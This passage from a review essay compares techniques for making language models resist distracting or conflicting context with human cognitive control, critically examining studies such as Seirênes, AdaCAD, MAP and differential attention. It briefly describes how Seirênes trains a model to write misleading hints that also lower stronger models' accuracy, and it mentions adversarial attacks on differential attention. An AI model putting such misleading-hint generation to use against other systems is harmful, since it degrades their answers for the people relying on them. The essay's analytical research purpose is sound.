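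This comparison exaggerates the value of the reminder. The heading and the final sentence appeared together, so either could have caused the improvement. The original prompts also contained a writing task, such as an essay, which the prompts with reminders left out. The models had one less task, which may explain why they often complied better than they had with no maths problems.

Following the format also seemed to make the models worse at solving the problems. Accuracy on a single maths problem was 3 to 11 points lower with a formatting instruction and reminder than with neither. This resembles a drawback of proactive control, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the instruction. Mittal's most striking result is that o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without an instruction to three problems with one. The model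 scored 54% with five problems, so the number of problems and the way the software extracted answers may have mattered more than the reminder.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studied models that had to keep a counter over many steps despite disruptions. The models made no counter errors when they received an exact reminder at every step, which worked better than neutral text of the same length. After a single reminder, 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later failed again. The sample is far too small to estimate how often recovered runs fail again. Because the reminder supplied the correct count, the method is practical only when another program can keep that count.

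*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing proactive and reactive control. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations. The same four models also rated how far each student drifted from the role. Some conversations had reminders at fixed points, while in others a reminder appeared only when the ratings showed drift past a threshold.

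Leins and colleagues found no evidence that reminding the model only after it drifted worked better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more. Repeating the full description of the role reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. A message that named the behaviours to correct reduced it by 87%. However, the monitor wrote this message from the same rating scale that the researchers used to measure drift, so it may have worked partly by telling the model what the raters were looking for.

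These conversations tested gradual drift rather than resistance to a distractor. The scheduled reminders were also less continuous than proactive control in people, because each one affected a single reply and then disappeared from the prompt.

### Practice and transfer in people

Practice can change how strongly people process a stimulus, as in the experiment where 20 days of naming shapes reversed the pattern of interference. Training general resistance to distraction is harder. Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children’s brains*, randomly assigned 235 children aged 6 to 13 to two versions of the same game for eight weeks. One group practised stopping a response at a signal, while the other practised responding quickly.

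The children who practised stopping went from stopping on 56% of attempts to 62%, and improvements on closely related measures lasted at least a year. But the practice had no effect on decision-making, schoolwork, reasoning, mental health, creativity or the brain measures. The improvement in stopping may also partly reflect caution, because these children took about 60 milliseconds longer to respond when there was no stop signal, and waiting longer makes it easier to stop.

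Other results are mixed. *EXAMINING MECHANISMS OF CHILDHOOD COGNITIVE CONTROL* reports that six weeks of practice at stopping improved several measures of control, while practice at monitoring the context did not. *The effects of inhibitory control training for preschoolers on reasoning ability* cites studies in which training changed young children's brain activity on a flanker task but not their performance. Practice in people therefore seems to transfer mostly to similar tasks, and the same may be true of training models on distractors.

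### A model that writes its own distractors

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of distracting prompts, but the model may learn to handle those and no others. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had the model keep writing new distractors for itself. They used reinforcement learning, with these steps for each maths problem:

- The model tries to solve the problem eight times, which gives a success rate p.
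- The same model, with a different instruction, writes two plausible but misleading hints.
- It tries the problem eight more times with each hint, which gives a success rate pₕ for that hint.
- Correct solutions earn a reward, with or without a hint. The hint earns a reward of p − pₕ.

If the model solves a problem 7 times out of 8 without a hint and 3 times out of 8 with one, the hint scores 0.5. If it solves the problem only 1 time out of 8 without a hint, no hint can score more than 0.125. The formula therefore gives higher scores to hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve. Training also drops a problem once every attempt succeeds, including those with hints. In one run, this removed 52% of the problems by step 206 and saved an estimated third of the computation.

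The hints usually begin with a sound step and then add a false one. In one problem, the task is to count the numbers n below 1,000 whose value stays the same when read in base b, where b is one more than the largest digit of n. The hint is to count only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The correct answer is 279: the 271 numbers that contain a 9, plus the numbers 1 to 8. Zhang and colleagues cite an answer of 271 as an example of the model following the hint. But in that solution the model called the hint incorrect, and its error was to miss the eight single-digit numbers. The hint may have contributed to the error by taking up attention, or the model might have made the same mistake without it.

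Training with hints improved accuracy on problems without hints. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of these problems, at competition and university level in maths. The middle column gives the better result where Zhang and colleagues tried more than one ordinary method.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning, same budget | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
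| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

The advantage over ordinary training was about 4 to 6 points, roughly half of the total gain. Making more attempts does not alone explain this advantage. In a 40-hour comparison on the same hardware, Seirênes also beat ordinary training that used 24 clean attempts per problem, the same number Seirênes makes with and without hints combined.

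Fixed hints helped less, even when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the hints lowered the success rate by more than 5 points in a training step. For Gemini's hints, the share of such steps fell from 3.9% in the first half of training to 1.0% in the second. For the evolving hints, it rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. The model apparently learned to overcome the fixed hints and then gained little from further training on them.

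The training transferred unevenly to other kinds of distractor. The next table shows how many points Qwen3-4B lost when Gemini 3 Flash added distractors to three sets of questions. For comparison, it includes InT, which trains models with helpful corrections.

| Questions with distractors | Before training | InT | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 2.96 | 7.39 | 3.05 |
| Broad exam questions | 9.39 | 8.25 | 4.91 |
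| Elementary science | 19.03 | 17.92 | 16.21 |

The loss on exam questions almost halved, even though the model was trained only on maths. Performance didn't improve on the grade-school problems, whose irrelevant sentences most resemble the brother's age in the apple problem, but the untrained model lost only 3 points on these, which left little room for improvement. The trained model still lost 16 points on the science questions, so training on misleading hints is far from a general solution.

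Hints from the 4-billion-parameter model also lowered average accuracy from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the hints exploit weaknesses that stronger models share. Comparing the hints with harmless text of the same length would help confirm this, because almost any added text can change some answers. The same training therefore also produces a tool for attacking other models, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

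Seirênes adds no tokens when people use the finished model, whereas filters and reminders require extra computation every time. Its extra computation comes during training, which uses 24 solutions and two hints per problem instead of eight solutions. Because the model trains on hints designed to mislead it, it might learn to disregard hints in general, including good ones. The distractor tests included no helpful hints, so they could not detect this. The reward that Lee, Jo and colleagues gave for finding useful information addresses this risk more directly.

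### What psychology added

Weston and Sukhbaatar drew on Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The idea for prompt repetition came from the one-way flow of information in transformers, and the idea for Seirênes came from adversarial training and programs that learn by playing against themselves. None of these remedies came from research on Stroop-like conflict. They resemble human control because they address a similar problem.

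Mittal started from psychological research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. People are more likely to forget an intention when they have to act on it long after forming it. The models showed a similar pattern. Adding a maths problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance by 50 points when the instruction was about how to end its answer, but hardly affected any model's compliance with instructions to avoid certain words. Predicting which kinds of instruction will suffer is more specific than predicting that longer prompts cause more errors. However, the study used only six prompts for each type of instruction, and a model may avoid a forbidden word because it was unlikely to use that word anyway.

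The uneven results of Seirênes fit the narrow transfer of training seen in people, but machine-learning researchers would have expected them anyway, because models often do worse on material unlike their training data. The improvement on clean maths problems is also consistent with narrow transfer, since the model practised them throughout.

If repeated reminders act like proactive control, Braver's theory predicts that they should make a model more likely to miss unexpected information that matters. The engineering accounts don't obviously predict this. Researchers could test it by giving an agent a long task and placing a relevant warning in one of its documents, such as a note that a file it is about to use is corrupted. They would repeat either the goal or neutral text of the same length at every step, and measure how often the agent acts on the warning. If reminders reduced errors from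 irrelevant documents but also made the agent overlook the warning more often, developers would have a reason to use them sparingly.

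## Remedies that detect conflict or redirect attention

Filters and reminders change the prompt, and training on distractors changes the model before anyone uses it. Other remedies act while the model computes its answer. They check for conflict, or they change how much weight each part of the prompt receives. This makes them the closest to human cognitive control, and some borrow its vocabulary. But a system with a part named after a brain area may work well for ordinary reasons, such as calling a model a hundred times instead of once. Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

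- Does the remedy copy a mechanism of human control, or only borrow its name?
- Do results get worse when researchers remove the borrowed part?
- Does the remedy beat a plain method that uses the same amount of computation?

### Correcting the prediction when context and memory disagree

Suppose a model learned in training that France had hosted the Summer Olympics twice, and then reads a newer document that gives the number as three. Models often stick to the outdated answer. Context-aware decoding (CAD) tries to correct this by running the model with and without the document and exaggerating the difference:

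new probability of y ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α.

Here x is the question, c is the context and y is a possible next token. The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the context made more likely, so a positive α pushes the prediction further in the direction of the context. CAD uses the same α for a whole set of questions. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, instead set α separately for every token, to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

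α = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p and q are a token's probabilities without and with the context, m is their average, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

The table shows two invented cases. α is 0.17 in the first and 0.02 in the second, where the document agrees with the model's memory.

| Document | Next token | Without document | With document | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
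|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, gives three | "two" | 95% | 55% | 7% | 43% |
| New, gives three | "three" | 5% | 45% | 93% | 57% |
| Old, gives two | "two" | 95% | 90% | 34% | 90% |
| Old, gives two | "three" | 4.9% | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Old, gives two | "Paris" | 0.1% | 4% | 63% | 4% |

Both methods correct the answer in the first case. In the second, the document makes "Paris" 40 times as likely but still improbable, and the fixed correction makes it the top answer. AdaCAD barely changes the prediction.

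Wang and colleagues tested four open models on six sets of questions. In one set, NQ-SWAP, every document contains a substituted answer that contradicts what the model is likely to remember. The next table gives average accuracy calculated from their scores.

| Method | NQ-SWAP | Other five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 53.8% | 60.5% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 76.6% | 42.0% |
| AdaCAD | 66.9% | 60.7% |

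AdaCAD's advantage over ordinary decoding comes almost entirely from the dataset built to contain conflict. Its larger reported gain, 14 points, is over CAD with a correction suited to NQ-SWAP.

A fairer test of the conflict signal compares AdaCAD with CAD using the best fixed α for each dataset, since both methods run the model twice per token. With Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD averaged 62.6% on the five ordinary datasets and the tuned CAD averaged 59.2%, so varying α helped. But ordinary decoding, which runs the model once per token, averaged 62.9%.

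The signal responds to conflict. When Wang and colleagues inserted the model's own answers into documents so that the two agreed, the highest α within an answer averaged 0.28, compared with 0.45 on NQ-SWAP. A graded signal also worked better than a yes-or-no one. COIECD, which sorts each case into conflict or no conflict, scored 50.8% on a sample of NQ-SWAP, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 62.8% for AdaCAD.

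The signal was less useful for summaries. The divergence tends to be low at the beginning of a long text, so Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3. AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's score from 76.7 to 85.1 on a measure of how faithful meeting summaries were to their transcripts. CAD with a fixed α of 0.5 achieved most of that improvement without detecting conflict, reaching 83.9.

Like conflict monitoring, AdaCAD measures disagreement and adjusts more when disagreement is high. But it descends from other methods that contrast two predictions, and it measures something different from the energy in the human theory. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 99% without the document and "three" a probability of 99% with it. The divergence is 0.92, so AdaCAD corrects strongly. Yet once the model has read the document, the two answers hardly compete, and the product of their probabilities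 is about 0.01. AdaCAD therefore makes its largest corrections in cases like this one, when the model has little need of them.

AdaCAD also assumes that the context is relevant and always pushes the prediction towards it, but irrelevant context needs the opposite correction. If the probabilities in the first case came from the apple problem, with 8 in place of "two", 20 in place of "three" and the brother's age as the context, AdaCAD would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 45% to 57%. A negative α would push the prediction away from the context, and at α = −1 the formula returns the prediction without the context. The divergence is the same whether a document corrects an outdated memory or an irrelevant number makes a correct calculation go wrong, so the sign of α has to be based on something else.

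Signals from inside the model have the same limitation, because they can reveal a conflict but not which side of it to trust. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compares the internal states that conflicting and consistent contexts produce. For most types of conflict, states in the middle to late layers distinguished the two with an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random conflicting case above a random consistent one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

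### A planner with a separate monitor

Another way to add control is to use a separate call to the model for checking. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) noted that models often propose impossible steps, such as walking between rooms with no connecting door, but can recognise the same steps as impossible when asked about them separately. Their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) runs GPT-4 in six roles, each with its own instructions and at most a few examples.

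| Module | What it does | Brain area they compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task Decomposer | Sets a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the result of a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain from there | Orbitofrontal cortex |
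| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which the researchers rewrote as moving numbers between three lists. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can't be placed after a larger number. Suppose list A contains 0 and 1, list B contains 2, and list C is empty, and the goal is to get 0, 1 and 2 into list C in that order. If the Actor proposes moving 1 to list B, the Monitor rejects the move because 2 is already there, and the Actor tries again. Moving 2 to list C would be legal. For each proposed move, the Predictor and Evaluator look two moves ahead, and MAP takes the one that appears to lead closest to the goal.

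The table compares MAP with the best result from a single call to GPT-4, with or without examples and written reasoning.

| Task | Best single call | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the larger of two rewards | 91% | 100% |
| Shortest route of four steps | 47% | 95% |
| New route after a connection changes | 69% | 85% |
| New route after the rewards change | 54% | 48% |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 46% | 74% |
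| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 5% | 24% |
| Logistics planning | 17% | 24% |
| Block stacking with arbitrary names | 10.6% | 27.4% |
| Questions needing several steps of reasoning | 84.7% | 87.7% |

None of these tasks directly measures distraction. The closest are the two in which earlier information becomes outdated. MAP did better when a connection changed and slightly worse when the rewards changed, but each task had only 13 problems, so the first difference is about two problems and the second is less than one.

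Mondal and colleagues also removed parts of MAP and tested it again on the three-disk puzzle. Without the Task Decomposer it solved 50% of the problems, and without looking ahead it solved 32%. It did worst without the Monitor, solving 27% and breaking the rules on 31% of its moves, compared with none in the other versions.

The Monitor, the part named after conflict monitoring, is therefore essential, but it checks rules rather than monitoring conflict. Its instructions contain the rules of the puzzle, and it checks one move against them and reports any mistake. Conflict monitoring detects competition between responses without identifying which one is wrong. The Monitor could reject a move that the Actor proposed with complete confidence, and it would pass two legal moves however closely they competed. In the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job.

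MAP also uses far more computation than the single calls. Tree-of-thought also makes many calls to explore possible moves, but has fewer specialised parts. The next table gives averages per three-disk problem.

| Method | Calls to the model | Tokens read and written | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with examples | 1 | 1,001 | 46% |
| Tree-of-thought | 46 | 34,174 | 6% |
| MAP | 149 | 123,634 | 74% |
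| MAP, reusing earlier results | 42 | 50,009 | 77% |

Tree-of-thought made about as many calls as the efficient version of MAP and did much worse, so extra calls alone do not explain MAP's gains. But tree-of-thought also did worse than a single call, which makes it a weak baseline. A more demanding baseline, which the comparison did not include, would generate about 40 complete solutions and keep one that a rule-checking program accepts. The comparison methods also relied mostly on GPT-4, so it is unclear how much a separate monitor would help current models that check their own steps while reasoning.

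*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version published in Nature Communications, presents these results as evidence that knowledge from cognitive neuroscience can improve planning. The results are good evidence for dividing planning into separate jobs. They are weaker evidence that neuroscience was the right guide for dividing it, because Mondal and colleagues also drew on reinforcement learning, which has long separated proposing actions from evaluating them. Mondal and colleagues say that the weaknesses of language models made the Monitor necessary.

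### Newer systems with psychological names

*PsychoAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose current mood and strongest memories push it towards certain responses, while its persona and relationships hold it back. A single controller weighs these influences before the agent acts. The designers call the controller "ACC-inspired only at the functional level" (ACC is the anterior cingulate cortex) and do not claim to simulate the brain. This design is closer to the human theory than MAP's Monitor is, because it brings competing pressures together in one place. To show that the comparison with the brain adds anything, researchers would have to test the agent with the controller replaced by a plain instruction to consider the same information.

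*Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system that carries out psychological research using four "operators": abstraction, metacognition, decomposition and autonomy. The paper presents them as computational analogues of human executive functions, but each builds on established engineering techniques. "Metacognition", for example, is a convenient label for a step in which the system checks its own work, and the name is not evidence that the step works as it does in people.

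An evaluation of a conflict monitor should count false alarms as well as detections, because a monitor that always warned would detect every conflict and be useless. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) evaluates two methods in which a model checks whether a lower-priority instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one. For each method, it reports the share of real conflicts detected and the share of harmless prompts that trigger a warning.

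Ji-An and colleagues found that models can report only some of their internal activity, so a model that monitors itself might also miss a conflict that its internal states reveal.

### Subtracting one attention pattern from another

Ordinary attention can't reduce an irrelevant token's weight to exactly zero. *Differential Transformer* (2024) changes the attention formula so that it can. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

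(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d))V,

where the model learns λ during training. If both sets give similar weight to irrelevant text, the subtraction removes it.

In the earlier softmax example, a useful token received 35% of the weight and 100 irrelevant tokens shared the other 65%. If the second set spreads its weight evenly over all 101 tokens and λ = 0.65, the useful token keeps a weight of 0.347, while the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens falls from 0.65 to 0.003. With λ = 0.8, their combined weight becomes −0.145, so the head subtracts some of their content from its output.

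Noise-cancelling headphones and electronic amplifiers inspired the subtraction, though it may look like inhibition. It lacks the main feature of cognitive control, because nothing in it detects a conflict and then adjusts the subtraction's strength for the next step.

The developers trained ordinary and differential models with about 3 billion parameters on the same data. They then hid sentences that each assigned a number to a city in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked for the numbers of particular cities. Both models were perfect when the text contained one such sentence. When it contained six and the models had to report the numbers of two cities, the differential model scored 85% and the ordinary one 55%. This improvement is relevant because the other cities' numbers are similar to the requested ones, and similar distractors do the most harm in many tests. The differential model also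 answered more questions about documents correctly, for example 46% instead of 36% on HotpotQA, but each set had only 100 questions.

In tests of smaller models matched in size and training computation, changing the number of heads in an ordinary transformer or adding the new normalisation step to it made almost no difference, so the gain came from differential attention. However, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) report in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* that differential attention takes significantly more computation and memory in practice, despite using the same number of parameters.

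Kong and colleagues trained their own version to find out why it works. As the noise-cancelling explanation predicts, the two sets of weights were similar for most tokens and less similar for the most important ones. But in all except the lowest layers, the resulting attention was spread more widely than in an ordinary transformer, with fewer weights near zero. Many tokens received negative weights, so the model used their content with the sign reversed instead of ignoring it. The heads also duplicated one another less, and training was more stable. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with distraction. *NDT* (2026) goes further by proposing to add the attention patterns together, on the view that each specialises in a different aspect of the text.

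Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, which adds a similar subtraction to an existing model. After training on 887 million tokens, it raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 language tests from 60.2 to 64.2. The best ordinary fine-tuning method reached 61.9 with the same data. Nearly all of that 2.3-point advantage comes from one test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, on which DEX scored 63.5 and the other method 38.5.

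According to *Differential Transformer V2*, the original design's normalisation step made large-scale training unstable because it can multiply a head's output by about 90 when the head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens. The second version removes this step. Ye, Dong and colleagues describe training the new version on trillions of tokens, but those runs had not finished when they wrote their note.

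Subtraction can also make a model easier to attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change to the input can push the two sets of weights in opposite directions, so that subtracting them adds the effects together. With λ = 0.8 and two equally sensitive sets, the difference can be from 0.2 to 1.8 times as sensitive as one set alone. In tests on images, attacks generally succeeded as often or more often against differential models, although stacking more layers gave some protection from small changes. The results show that a model can get better at ignoring accidental noise while getting worse at resisting a deliberate attack. Because the attacks altered pixels, the results do not show whether prompt injection would also become easier.

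*Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) proposes a simpler change that reduces attention to unneeded tokens and adds no parameters. With it, models predicted ordinary web text as well as standard transformers with about twice as many heads and parameters in their attention components. The modified models could also discard much of the stored context. With 2,048 tokens of context, they needed 47 times less memory for attention than standard transformers that predicted equally well. This addresses the question about computation better than most remedies do. Selective attention is also a central term in psychology, but predicting web text does not test whether a model resists a distractor that suggests a wrong answer.

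### Measuring load and steering against it

The previous two remedies require training a model with a different attention mechanism. Gupta and colleagues tried to help existing models by first measuring the burden that a prompt's presentation adds. Their Extraneous Load Score, introduced with CogLoadBench, uses a small neural network to distinguish easy from hard presentations of the same problem, based on 30 features of a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. These include how strong the activity is, how much it changes between layers and how well the internal representation of the context matches that of the question. The table compares the score's AUC on new problems with that of a simple classifier of the model's internal states.

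| Change in presentation | Prompt length | Simple classifier | Extraneous Load Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| More similar distractors | 0.488 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| Added second task | 0.787 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled lines | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Missing details to infer | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

Excluding the number of distractors, which can be determined perfectly from prompt length, the score's average AUC is 0.907, compared with about 0.85 for the simple classifier. The two methods differ mainly in recognising similar distractors.

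A high AUC doesn't prove that the score measures one general kind of load. A prompt with a second task contains extra instructions, and a classifier could learn to recognise those instead of load. When the researchers left one type of change out of training and tested the score on it, the average AUC fell to 0.650, with results close to chance for similarity, second tasks and missing details. Adding four pairs of examples of the new type raised the average to 0.850. The score seems to combine several detectors that are easy to retrain. In its favour, it hardly changed when the problems became harder, even though accuracy on analogies fell by 57 points.

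Gupta and colleagues then tried to reduce the load directly. For real questions about contracts and scientific papers, they recalibrated the score to predict how much a presentation would lower the model's results. They found a direction w in several of the model's layers along which the predicted loss increased, and changed each token's vector h in the context to

h′ = h + α(h · w)w, with α below zero,

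before restoring the vector's original length. At α = −0.5, for instance, this halves the part of the vector that points along w.

Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of load, steering raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points on a scale of 100. Steering in a random direction changed it by −0.03, and two established steering methods changed it by +0.05 and −0.17. The average gain is probably real, but only one of the 12 individual gains exceeded twice its standard error. The average gain is also much smaller than the losses of more than 20 points that extra passages caused in the same kinds of documents.

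Steering uses little extra computation, so it does better than MAP on the third question, but it achieves far less. This is probably because a direction can predict a problem without causing it, as Russinovich found with injected instructions. Masking intrusion heads recovered much more accuracy than steering, perhaps because Kukreja and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the right answer and marked the irrelevant text for the mask.

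The steering also has no counterpart in cognitive load theory, on which the score is based. In that theory, a teacher can remove the burden of a poor presentation by presenting the material better. For a language model, the equivalent is to group related lines, name things explicitly and leave out unrelated problems. Since disordered lines did so much damage in CogLoadBench, a detector may be more useful for deciding when to rewrite a prompt than for finding a direction to suppress.
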